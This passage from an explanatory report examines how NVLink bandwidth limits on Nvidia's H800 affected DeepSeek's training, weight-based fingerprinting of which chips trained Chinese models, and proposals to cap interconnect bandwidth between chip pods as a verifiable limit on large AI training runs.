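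PCIe Gen 5 carries 64 GB/s in each direction, about a third of the H800's NVLink bandwidth and a seventh of the H100's. It also carries traffic to and from other nodes, since the network card connects to the chip over PCIe.

But the card also computes more slowly, so it needs less data per second. Under the 2023 rules, exporting even a workstation chip requires prior notification if its computing score is 4,800 or more. If Nvidia kept the card below that, its 16-bit speed is at most 300 trillion operations per second, less than a third of the H800's. Relative to each chip's computing speed, the card's PCIe link is then about as fast as the H800's NVLink.

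The same assumption helps explain the higher running costs. The card draws 600 watts to perform 300 trillion operations per second. That is about 2.8 times as much power per operation as an H800, which draws up to 700 watts.

### Why small models are the easy case

A small model can avoid nearly all the traffic that needs fast links. At 10 bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 70 GB, so each 84 GB card can hold a complete copy with a little room for activations, and data parallelism is enough.

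The gradients take up 14 GB at 2 bytes each, so each card sends about 28 GB per step. With a 400-gigabit network card for every chip, this takes 0.56 seconds. A card doing 120 trillion useful operations per second needs about 0.35 milliseconds to train on one token. Training on 1,600 tokens per card therefore takes about as long as the transfer. With a batch of 4 million tokens, a developer could use up to about 2,500 cards before the network slowed training. The real limit would be lower, because gradients only become available during the backward pass.

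Researchers had already trained somewhat larger models this way. *MEPipe* (2025), from a team at Tsinghua University, describes training Llama models on 64 RTX 4090s, whose PCIe links are half as fast as the new card's. Each 4090 has only 24 GB of memory, so the team had to divide each model among several cards. It used pipeline parallelism and cut each passage of text into slices, which reduces the activations each card stores without the heavy traffic of tensor parallelism. A 13-billion-parameter model reached 35% utilisation, and the team calculated that training it was 2.5 times as cost-effective as on A100s.

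### Could desktop cards train a model like V3?

A model like V3 would be much harder to train on these cards, though bandwidth might not be the main obstacle. V3's routing relies on NVLink being much faster than InfiniBand. Over PCIe, forwarding a token inside a node is hardly faster than sending it over the network. The developer could send each expert its own copy of the token directly, but this would double the network traffic.

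Each card would also take at least three times as long as an H800 to do the arithmetic for a token. Even with twice the traffic, it would therefore need less bandwidth than DeepSeek did to overlap the transfer with computation. This only works if every card has its own fast network connection, which DeepSeek's nodes had but ordinary workstations do not.

Matching the peak speed of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would take at least 6,750 cards. 정's article reports that Chinese companies have ordered more than 10 million, but that Nvidia plans to make only about 6 million over the next one to two years. According to Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026), Chinese buyers expected only tens of thousands by early 2027 and want them mainly to run finished models. One company could perhaps gather enough for a run of V3's size, but a run the size of Grok 4's would need more than half a million.

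## Did DeepSeek depend on other chips, and what have people concluded from its success?

DeepSeek probably trained V3 on H800s, but outsiders can't rule out H100s, and the company apparently had many other chips for research. Most of the later debate was about how many chips Chinese companies could get. Only one of the main conclusions, that the 2022 rule limited the wrong quantity, is about bandwidth.

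### Did DeepSeek really use H800s?

DeepSeek reports using 2,048 H800s for V3 and 512 for R1. If it had used H100s, it would have had a reason to hide them. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* points out that the H100 was never legally available in China, so reporting their use would have meant admitting to a breach of US law. CSIS also mentions Chinese news reports that DeepSeek trained R1 on H100s.

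The analyst Ben Thompson, whom CSIS cites, defends DeepSeek's account by arguing that many of its techniques are ideal for chips with limited bandwidth. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the techniques relieve the InfiniBand bottleneck, which H100 clusters also have. Avoiding tensor parallelism fits the H800 better, but Nvidia's engineers also use little tensor parallelism when they train V3 on H100s.

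The published chip-hours also can't show whether DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s or H100s. The two chips compute at the same speed, and the H800's slower NVLink probably added only a few days to V3's training, so a run on H100s would have taken almost as many chip-hours.

But DeepSeek had little reason to look for anything better than H800s while it could buy them legally. CSIS cites reporting by The Information that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while the A800 and H800 were on sale. CSIS's industry sources say smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024, after DeepSeek could have stocked up on H800s but before it released V3.

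If DeepSeek did secretly use H100s, V3 would no longer be an example of training over slow NVLink, but Kimi K2 and the MiniMax models still would be. The estimate of a few days would hardly change, because it depends on how much data a model like V3 has to move.

### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

*DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis analysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips (H100s, H800s and H20s). DeepSeek shared them with its parent company, High-Flyer, and the two used them for trading and running finished models as well as for research and training. The table shows the estimate as CSIS reports it and the number of H100s with the same peak 16-bit speed.

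| Chip | Estimated number | Equivalent in H100s | Could Nvidia sell it to China without a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,200 | Until 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | No |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | Yes, at the time of the estimate |

The 50,000 Hopper chips therefore had the peak speed of about 24,500 H100s, because most of them were H20s.

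The estimate relies on anonymous industry sources, and it changed as people repeated it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, first spoke of 50,000 H100s, then corrected this to a mix of three types of chip in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. The policy researchers Heim and Huang wrote of a reported cluster of 50,000 H800s in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*.

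The H100s are the most contentious part. Nvidia said DeepSeek's advances were "fully export control compliant", while Amodei argues that any H100s DeepSeek had must have been smuggled. Amodei's conclusion doesn't quite follow, because Chinese companies could legally rent H100s abroad, and Patel and colleagues describe access to the chips, not ownership.

On this estimate, V3's training cluster used about a fifth of DeepSeek's H800s. The rest still mattered for V3, because developers run many experiments before a final training run. Heim and Huang think access to the larger stock was probably crucial for developing the methods that let DeepSeek train V3 on a cluster that small.

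### What the $5.6 million covers

In early 2025, many headlines put the cost of V3 at about $6 million. The figure comes from a table in which DeepSeek multiplies the chip-hours for V3 by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
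| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek says the total leaves out earlier research and test runs. The total also leaves out salaries, data and the price of the cluster. Patel and colleagues say compressed attention alone took a team several months to develop, and they estimate DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion.

Buying the cluster would cost roughly $50 million, far more than the rental price. Amodei puts the price of 50,000 Hopper chips at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each, so 2,048 chips would cost about $41 million. The network would add about $9 million, at the $4,400 per connection that Zhao and colleagues estimate. DeepSeek could use the cluster for other models afterwards, so it would be wrong to attribute the full cost to V3.

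The $5.6 million figure is still useful for comparing one training run with another. Amodei says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. By his estimate, V3 was several times cheaper, not hundreds of times cheaper as it seemed when people compared the $5.6 million with an American company's whole budget.

Slow links hardly affect the figure. If they made pre-training 4% longer, they added about $200,000.

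### Identifying chips from a model's weights

Outsiders used to have no practical way to check which chips a developer had trained a model on. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* said that buying H800s and reproducing DeepSeek's results would be slow and expensive, and suggested looking for indirect clues instead.

In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published Unemployment Labs' study *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after Hopper. The study's method needs only a model's weights, or parameters.

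The method relies on how training software sets a model's initial values. Before training starts, a generator fills the model with numbers that look random but are fully determined by one starting number, the seed. The chip splits the work among many threads that run in parallel, each with its own fixed sequence of numbers. In simplified form, the first thread fills the first position, the second fills the second, and so on. Once every thread has filled one position, the first thread fills the next free one.

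The number of threads depends on the chip. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, explains that a large model's initialisation uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processor blocks:

| Chips | Processor blocks | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (server version), H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

The first thread's second number therefore goes into position 270,337 on an H800 but position 303,105 on a B200. With the same seed, both chips produce the same numbers but put most of them in different positions.

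Training then changes most of the values, but parameters for words that never appear in the training text stay almost unchanged, and many others keep a faint statistical link to their starting values. DePue's team searched for the seed and number of threads that best reproduced these traces, then tested the answer on parameters it had left out of the search.

A search through about 6 trillion combinations will produce some good matches by chance. Unemployment Labs calculates that the best chance match should be about 8 standard deviations above the average. For the six models it links to Blackwell, the best matches were 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above the average. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware.

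The six models come from four Chinese companies, all of which had previously used Hopper chips:

| Developer | Earlier model with a Hopper fingerprint | Models with a Blackwell fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash and V4-Pro (April 2026) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) and K3.1-Pro (November 2026) |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) |
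| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) |

The newest models that the team could analyze from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still show signs of Nvidia's Hopper chips. Alibaba and Zhipu didn't name their chips in their own reports, so this helps narrow down which ones they used.

### What the fingerprint can't tell

The method can't distinguish an H800 from an H100. Nvidia slowed the H800's links but left it with the same 132 processor blocks, so both chips place the initial values in the same way. V3's fingerprint is what one would expect if DeepSeek used either chip. When Unemployment Labs lists a model as trained on H800s, it is repeating what the developer said.

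The fingerprint also shows only which chips created the initial values. A developer could create those values on one cluster and train on another, though it would have little reason to. The fingerprint does not show where the chips were. A Chinese company could have rented them abroad, so a match does not prove that anyone broke export law.

One other type of chip, AMD's MI300X, could produce the Blackwell pattern. The US also restricts this chip, and in an unusual configuration it has the same number of active blocks as a Blackwell chip. According to Owen, the team ruled it out for V4-Flash by checking 377 values that the two companies' chips calculate slightly differently. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The test was inconclusive for the other five models, but the team considers AMD very unlikely because a developer would have had to configure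 a whole cluster this way.

### Allegations about the newer chips

US officials and journalists had already alleged that DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model with thousands of smuggled chips. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Nvidia said such smuggling "seems far-fetched" and that it had seen no evidence of it.

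In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips (TBPN Digest, *Deepseek's next model reportedly trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). The chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Particle.news' *DeepSeek Withholds New AI Model From U.S. Chipmakers*. The fingerprints of the two V4 models support the claim about the type of chip, but not the location.

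Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, made a different allegation about Moonshot, saying it had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) makes a much broader claim, estimating that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China.

*The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank IFP, argues that DeepSeek's V3 cluster probably breached the separate US restriction on chips for Chinese supercomputers. The cluster was far below that rule's threshold for 64-bit arithmetic, at about 2 petaflops against a limit of 100, so the argument presumably relies on the rule's 32-bit threshold. If IFP is right, DeepSeek's H800s were legal to buy, but not for use in that cluster.

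### "The 2022 rule limited the wrong quantity"

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, calls the H800 exports "an initial mistake now corrected". It argues that the US limited the chips' bandwidth but not their computing speed, which mattered much more for training.

Part of the mistake was underestimating how quickly Nvidia could produce a new chip for China. Government sources told CSIS that officials had expected this to take several years, leaving Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017. They did not realise that Nvidia could slow the links on finished A100s by blowing tiny fuses built into the chip. Former officials say the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022, ten months before the rule changed. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion over roughly the year when the A800 and H800 were legal, though this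 includes chips for other uses.

Lin and Heim argue that a faster correction would have left DeepSeek with H20s, which compute 6.7 times more slowly than H100s. On the same number of H20s, V3's pre-training would probably have taken nearly three times as long. Cutting computing speed would therefore have slowed DeepSeek far more than cutting NVLink bandwidth did.

This conclusion applies only to bandwidth cuts as mild as the H800's. A cap thousands of times tighter might have slowed training more than using the H20 would have.

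### "V3 does not test the later controls"

Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, argues that V3's success does not mean export controls failed. He says DeepSeek's H800s were probably shipped to China before the October 2023 ban, and its H20s were still legal. Heim and Huang also date the real restrictions to October 2023. They expected the effect to be delayed, because Chinese companies could keep using their existing data centres and would have difficulty only when they needed to expand or upgrade them.

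This argument is right about V3. DeepSeek could have bought the chips for it before the later rules came into force, so V3 is weak evidence about those rules. The argument is harder to apply to the models of 2026. If the fingerprints are right, DeepSeek and Moonshot trained their latest models on chips that the later controls were meant to keep from them. Those models would then be better evidence about enforcement, and about the gap that let companies rent chips abroad, than about how well a developer can manage with permitted chips.

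The argument and the later evidence both concern which chips a company can get and how many, not how fast those chips can exchange data.

### "Scarcity made DeepSeek efficient"

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggests that the controls may be speeding up China's progress by pushing engineers to do more with limited computing power. Angela Zhang, a law professor quoted by CSIS, calls China's efficiency gains a direct response to the restrictions.

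This is partly true. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism because the H800's NVLink was slow, and CSIS accepts that Chinese companies favoured techniques that suited the H800.

But DeepSeek's engineers were already saving bandwidth in 2021, before the controls, when they still worked for High-Flyer. American companies were making their models more efficient too. Amodei estimates that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. He adds a factor of two because he considers V3 weaker than the best American models of the previous year. On that trend V3 should have cost about eight times less than they did, and he thinks it was in line with the trend at best.

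Lin and Heim add that scarcity makes it harder to discover efficient methods, because a company with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. If scarcity were an advantage on balance, they argue, small start-ups would lead the field. Companies with more chips can also adopt DeepSeek's methods, especially since DeepSeek published them.

DeepSeek may have saved computing power in another way, by training on the output of American models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it was reviewing signs of this, and CSIS considers the evidence quite strong, partly because DeepSeek's early models often identified themselves as ChatGPT. This could have reduced the amount of training V3 needed, but it would not have made data move faster between H800s.

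The scarcity argument mixes up two limits, slow NVLink and a shortage of chips. The first explains a few of DeepSeek's engineering choices, while the second gives a company a reason to save computing power of every kind.

### "The number of chips was the real constraint"

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. He estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power to match the best results elsewhere.

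CSIS attributes a similar gap of two to four times to using H800s instead of H100s. Liang's remarks, as quoted by Heim and Huang, don't support this. He describes a twofold gap in the computing power needed for the same results and another twofold gap in how much a model learns from its data. Slow links can't explain the second gap, and they account for only a few per cent of V3's training time.

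Zhao and colleagues also say that regulation limited the number of chips, keeping DeepSeek's network to just over 2,000, but they do not specify which rules. If SemiAnalysis is right that DeepSeek had about 10,000 H800s, a shortage cannot fully explain the network's size. DeepSeek may have needed the remaining chips for other work or had them in other data centres.

More chips would have saved DeepSeek much more time than faster links. With three times as many H800s running at the same efficiency, V3's pre-training would have taken 18 days instead of 54. If communication had taken no time, the original cluster would still have needed about 42 days.

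The number of chips also limits what a company can do with a finished model. After R1 became popular, DeepSeek had outages and temporarily stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks a lack of computing capacity is more likely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* similarly argues that controls do more to limit China's total resources for training than to stop any single project.

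Chip supply was still a problem in late 2026. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back* that new US rules on chips and overseas data centres will probably slow Chinese model development, and that companies including Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans.

### Does the move to Blackwell mean the H800 was inadequate?

DeepSeek and Moonshot would have had good reasons to switch to Blackwell even if the H800's links had been perfect. In Nvidia's benchmarks, a GB300 trains V3 three to four times as fast as DeepSeek's H800s did. It also has more memory, and companies could no longer buy new H800s legally.

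DeepSeek could have run short of H800s for its newer, larger models even if each chip was still good enough. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips if the run took two to three months, though the full range is 750 to 6,000. (The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported.) At three to four H800s per Blackwell chip, V4-Pro would have taken roughly 6,000 to 10,000 H800s, which is most or all of what SemiAnalysis thinks DeepSeek had.

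Bandwidth may have been part of the attraction. Four of the six models have the fingerprint of the GB200 or GB300, whose 72-chip NVLink racks train large mixture-of-experts models faster than eight-chip nodes do. But the other two match the B200 or B300, which Nvidia sells in eight-chip nodes, so fast links across a rack can't have been essential for every developer.

Moonshot was still using H800s for Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026, more than two years after the US banned H800 sales to China.

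## How tight must a bandwidth limit be to stop a large training run?

Scher and Thiergart estimate that a cap of 125 KB/s on each group of 128 chips would make a training run like Llama 3.1 405B's take about 100 times as long, even with methods that need 10,000 times less communication than ordinary training. The network cards of 128 H800s can together send data about 50 million times as fast as the cap would allow, so DeepSeek's success with H800s is weak evidence about how well such a cap would work.

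### Fixed sets and pods

Many plans for international AI agreements would limit the links between chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals with detailed enforcement measures and found that five restrict bandwidth or latency.

The idea goes back to 2024, when Kulp and colleagues described a "fixed set." Manufacturers would tightly connect a small number of chips and make it hard to network them with any others.

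Scher and Thiergart adapted this for chips already in data centres. Operators would divide the chips into groups called pods, and networking equipment at the edge of each pod would enforce the limit, so nobody would have to redesign the chips.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) compares the two approaches. Limits in a building's cables and switches are quick to install but need continuing oversight. Limits inside the chip are harder to remove but would probably take manufacturers several years to develop.

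A pod has to be large enough to run a finished model efficiently. In 2024 the best models fit in the memory of about ten chips but ran more efficiently on a larger number. Scher and Thiergart chose 128 chips, the number that held one copy of Llama 3.1 405B during most of its pre-training. Much smaller pods would also restrict the use of large models. Eight H100s, for example, cannot hold Llama 3.1 405B at 2 bytes per parameter.

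### Gradients and text

The proposals rely on a difference between training a model and running it. In ordinary training, copies of the model have to combine their gradients at every step, but copies that serve users do not need to exchange anything with each other. Each one takes in a question and sends back an answer, and even a long answer is only a few kilobytes of text.

Scher and Thiergart use Llama 3.1 405B to show how large the difference is:

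1. **Gradients.** At 2 bytes each, 405 billion gradients take up 810 GB. A training step took about 6.2 seconds, so each pod would have to send and receive about 131 GB/s.
2. **Text.** Meta reported that 16 chips could read about 5,000 tokens of users' text per second, which scales up to 40,000 for a pod of 128. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one. That makes 85 KB/s. Writing answers is slower and needs only about 17 KB/s.
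3. **The gap.** Gradients therefore need about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as text.
4. **Better training methods.** Scher and Thiergart assume that a developer could synchronise 100 times less often and compress the data 100-fold each time. Training would then need only 13.1 MB/s.
5. **The cap.** They suggest 125 KB/s in each direction, or 1 megabit per second. This is about 1.5 times what text needs and about a hundredth of what the improved training method needs.

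Under this cap, exchanging Llama's gradients once in the ordinary way would take 75 days. With the improved method, the pods would need 18 hours to synchronise after every 10 minutes or so of computing, so a two-month run would take about 17 years.

Scher and Thiergart present the numbers as an illustration, and the 10,000-fold allowance is the least certain of them. If developers could train with even less communication, the cap would slow them less.

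### How far this is from the H800

At 50 GB/s each, the network cards of 128 H800s can together send 6.4 TB/s:

6.4 TB/s ÷ 125 KB/s ≈ 51 million

When 128 chips share the cap, each gets about 1 KB/s, slower than a dial-up modem. By comparison, the H100's NVLink is only 2.25 times as fast as the H800's.

DeepSeek, for example, divided its V3 model among 16 pipeline groups of 128 chips. V3 represents each token by 7,168 numbers, or about 14 KB at 2 bytes each, and the cluster processed about 3.2 million tokens per second. If each group were a pod, sending activations from one to the next would take about 45 GB/s, or 360,000 times the cap.

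Overlapping communication with computation, as DeepSeek did, cannot hide a transfer that takes hundreds of thousands of times as long as the computation. Improving DeepSeek's method would not be enough, so a developer under the cap would need a different way of training.

### Splitting one model between pods

Pipeline parallelism narrows the gap between training traffic and text traffic, because only activations and their gradients have to cross the capped links. Llama represents each token by 16,384 numbers, which take up about 15,000 times as much space as the token's text, compared with a ratio of 1.5 million for full gradients.

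Scher and Thiergart therefore checked whether a developer could get around the cap this way. They imagined 128 pods that each hold part of one model, which is 128 times as deep as Llama but represents each token with only 5,000 numbers. At 125 KB/s, 12.5 tokens per second could pass from pod to pod. Even if compression raised this to 1,250, the run would process tokens about 2,000 times more slowly than Llama's did.

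This comparison overstates the cap's effect, because a model that large would train slowly anyway. If it needs 128 times as much arithmetic per token as Llama, the same chips could process only about 20,000 tokens per second without a cap. The cap then slows training by a factor of about 16 with the compression and 1,600 without it. The run would be impractical with or without the cap. Training on 15 trillion tokens would take 380 years at the capped rate of 1,250 tokens per second and about 23 years without the cap.

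### What one pod can do alone

A developer can also train on a single pod. If the model fits in that pod's memory, even the tightest cap can slow training by at most a factor of N, where N is the number of pods that would otherwise have shared the work.

Llama's cluster had the equivalent of 128 pods, so training on one pod would take about 128 times as long. With the improved training method, Scher and Thiergart's cap already makes training take about 100 times as long. A tighter cap would therefore add little delay for this model unless training methods improve further.

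V3's cluster was equivalent to only 16 pods of 128 H800s. One such pod could pre-train V3 in about 2.4 years without sending any gradients outside the pod. At the speed Nvidia reported in August 2026, a single rack of 72 GB300s would need just over a year.

A bandwidth cap is therefore much better at preventing the largest runs than at preventing another run the size of V3's. A run the size of Grok 4's, with about 150 times V3's computation, would take the same rack more than 150 years. To delay smaller runs, an agreement would need smaller pods or a separate limit on how much computing each pod may do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* raises the concern that a developer could split a large run into parts that each respect the limit. It recommends bandwidth limits only alongside measures that track or cap total computing.

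### The 2026 prototype

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured the difference between training and text on real hardware. They used two nodes with two A100s each, joined by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link, and recorded the traffic with a small program on each node.

| Workload | Traffic between nodes |
|---|---|
| Training two small language models (one dense, one mixture-of-experts) | 2 to 3 GB/s |
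| Generating text with Llama 2 70B | About 10 KB/s |
| Generating one image every two seconds | Up to 700 KB/s |
| Generating five-second videos | Below 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |

Generating videos needed less bandwidth than generating images because the chips took so long to make each video. In all these tests, a threshold of 1 MB/s separated training from running a finished model, except when the operator first loaded the model. The prototype also raises an alert if more than 2 GB crosses the link in an hour.

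Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe how two parties could use such a system. The verifier, for example a foreign government, proposes a limit and supplies the monitoring software. The AI developer installs it, confirms that it covers every link between nodes, and shares the readings. If the developer's normal work needs more bandwidth, the two sides can negotiate a different limit.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that a hard limit of 1 MB/s would keep training from finishing in a reasonable time, but their experiment did not test how much a cap slows training. It used 1 MB/s as a threshold for raising an alert, and they report no run with the link throttled to that speed. Arithmetic supports their conclusion for ordinary training, since data that moves at 2 GB/s would take 2,000 times as long to send at 1 MB/s.

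The prototype also has no real protection against cheating, because its software runs on the developer's own machines and the developer could falsify the readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable". The software takes a reading only every 15 seconds, and it covers the main network card and PCIe but not, for example, the separate network that operators use to manage servers. A physical limiter would not depend on accurate readings, though inspectors would still have to find every link.

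The tests also used four A100s without NVLink, a setup very different from a modern cluster. The models were small enough to run on one or two chips, and the tests did not cover the experiments that take up much of a developer's computing, or other uses of AI chips such as weather simulation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin want to repeat the tests on more realistic hardware, then look for weaknesses and for legitimate work that needs unusually high bandwidth.

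### Faster chips need a looser cap

Scher and Thiergart's cap would now be too tight for a busy rack, because chips process text much faster than in the Llama figures. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a rack of 72 chips running DeepSeek-R1 handles up to 10,000 tokens per second per chip. At that rate and 2 bytes per token, the rack would need about 1.4 MB/s, more than ten times the suggested cap.

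This makes it harder to slow training without slowing text. By the same rough estimate, R1's gradients take up 1.34 TB and a training step lasts about 10 seconds, so ordinary training needs about 134 GB/s in each direction. That is still nearly 100,000 times what text needs. But with the 10,000-fold allowance for better methods, training would need only 13.4 MB/s, and a cap of 1.4 MB/s would slow it by a factor of nine or ten. Compressing the text more would allow a tighter cap, which would slow training further.

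An average rack needs far less. Josh Clymer's essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* divides Google's total traffic of 480 trillion tokens per month across the equivalent of about 3 million H100s. That gives roughly 6,000 tokens per second, or 20 KB/s, for a rack equal to 100 H100s. Clymer therefore suggests a cap of 100 KB/s. But Google also uses its chips for other work, including training, so the racks that serve users must handle more than this average.

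An agreement could set a low cap and accept that the busiest racks would slow down, or set a higher one and rely on other measures to hinder training. Either way, the parties would have to revise the cap as chips and models change.

### Lucid Computing's looser design

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a cap of 125 MB/s for each rack of 72 chips, 1,000 times as high as Scher and Thiergart's. Lucid, a company that develops ways to verify how AI chips are used, wanted to leave room for prompts with many images, which could need 30 to 60 MB/s. It estimates that training under this cap would still take at least 350 times as long, and more likely 1,000 to 10,000 times.

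The estimate is higher despite the looser cap because it concerns a much larger model. Lucid assumes that a rack is just big enough to run today's largest models, which it puts at about 6 trillion parameters, and that the developer wants to train one with 60 trillion. Training takes more memory than running a model, and training this one would take about 480 TB. A GB200 rack has 13.5 TB of fast memory on its AI chips, or 30.5 TB if the developer also uses the memory of its ordinary processors. Even then, the model would have to be spread over at least 16 racks, and activations would have to cross the capped links between them.

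Lucid adds a router that sends each incoming request to a random rack. This makes little difference to users' questions, because any rack can answer them. But a training run needs to send activations to the racks that hold the next layers, and the router would send most of them to the wrong racks.

The lower estimate of the slowdown works as follows:

1. Each token crosses 15 boundaries between racks on the way forward and 15 on the way back, for a total of 30.
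2. Each crossing carries about 8 KB, assuming fourfold compression. That makes about 246 KB per token.
3. Only one delivery in 16 reaches a useful rack, so each token uses up about 3.9 MB of bandwidth.
4. Without the limits, each rack would contribute about 12,000 tokens per second. Keeping up that speed would take 47 GB/s per rack, about 375 times the cap.

Random routing accounts for a factor of 16 in this result. If the developer could choose which racks sit behind each router, it could avoid most of the misdirected deliveries. Lucid calculates that the cap alone would slow training by a factor of about 25 to 220. It recommends that auditors assign racks to routers at random and change the assignment regularly.

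These are estimates for a design that Lucid has not yet built or tested, and an AI research tool produced the detailed analysis behind them. They do not apply to models that fit in one rack. The slowdown would be much smaller for a model slightly larger than today's models than for one ten times their size.

The table compares the limits with the H800's network:

| Limit | Chips that share it | Speed in each direction | Share per chip |
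|---|---|---|---|
| H800 network cards, no cap | 128 | 6.4 TB/s | 50 GB/s |
| Lucid Computing | 72 | 125 MB/s | 1.7 MB/s |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 | 1 MB/s | 500 KB/s |
| Clymer | About 100 | 100 KB/s | About 1 KB/s |
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 | 125 KB/s | About 1 KB/s |

Even Lucid's cap leaves each chip with about 29,000 times less network bandwidth than an H800 had.

### How soon could limiters be ready?

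The equipment is fairly simple. Clymer thinks that governments could securely disconnect the fast cables between racks with a year of preparation, replacing them with ordinary connections of perhaps 100 MB/s. Secure limiters for much lower speeds could be ready in the same time. (Clymer's summary gives their limit as 100 kilobits per second, but the calculation behind it uses 100 kilobytes, which is eight times as much.)

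Scher and Thiergart estimate that their version would take less than two years. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say engineers could install a basic software monitor or limiter in a few weeks, though it would offer little security. They also point to a 2026 hardware prototype by Amodo, which uses network cards with their own processors to limit the bandwidth of individual trays in a rack.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. But the estimates above cover only the time needed for the equipment, not the time governments would need to agree on a limit and give inspectors access.

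### Loading a model

A strict cap would make it almost impossible to load a model. Moving Llama's 810 GB into a pod at 125 KB/s would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that occasionally opens a fast connection, for example once every 48 hours. Loading the model over a 50 GB/s connection would take about 16 seconds.

A fast connection could also carry training data, so the parties would have to control how developers use it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first loading the model onto a server that the verifier trusts, which would check the files and pass them on to the pod. If the switch opened the fast connection only for incoming data, developers could still load a model, but the switch would block the updates that pods have to send out when they train together.

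### Inspecting the links

The cap works only if the pod has no other way to communicate. A hidden radio device running at 500 megabits per second, as fast as a 5G phone, would have 500 times the permitted bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart propose cameras, random inspections, checks on the supply of network equipment and possibly a metal enclosure around each pod to block radio signals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds tamper-resistant enclosures and logs of which chips have communicated.

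Inspectors would only have to confirm where the cables go and how much data passes through them. The data could stay encrypted, and inspectors would not need to see the model, its code or users' data, which may make the system easier for rival governments to accept. Because the two sides might not trust each other's limiters, Lucid suggests installing two in a row, one made by each side, so that both enforce the cap.

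The flexibility of this equipment is also a weakness, because a government that left the agreement could put the fast links back.

### Images, agents and other legitimate work

Images are harder to accommodate than text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's image test stayed below 1 MB/s, but it produced only one image every two seconds. At the same rate per chip, a pod of 128 chips would send up to about 45 MB/s, hundreds of times Scher and Thiergart's cap. Better compression would help, but probably not enough. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping most pods for text and monitoring the rest more closely, or letting models take in images but produce only text.

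AI agents also search the web, run programs and retrieve files. Under Lucid's design, the model would write a request for such an action, and a separate computer outside the pod would carry it out and return the result as a new prompt. Lucid expects most text services to need only modest changes, but the design would disrupt the work of researchers who use the chips directly or fine-tune models on them.

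### Reinforcement learning

Clymer doubts that bandwidth limits alone would slow training much, because reinforcement learning consists largely of generating text, which the cap has to permit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin likewise say their results apply mainly to pre-training all of a model's parameters. Scher and Thiergart see a similar problem if developers start using most of their computing power to generate training text for later models.

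Clymer would be confident of a substantial slowdown only if verifiers added at least one of three measures:

- proof that the declared work accounts for more than 95% of the chips' computing or memory
- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes
- rerunning samples of the model's work so accurately that less than 0.01% of the traffic could hide anything else

No one had demonstrated any of these to the necessary standard when Clymer wrote the essay. Clymer later added that developing them at short notice seemed feasible, and expected some prototypes within months.

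## How far can low-communication training get under a tight limit?

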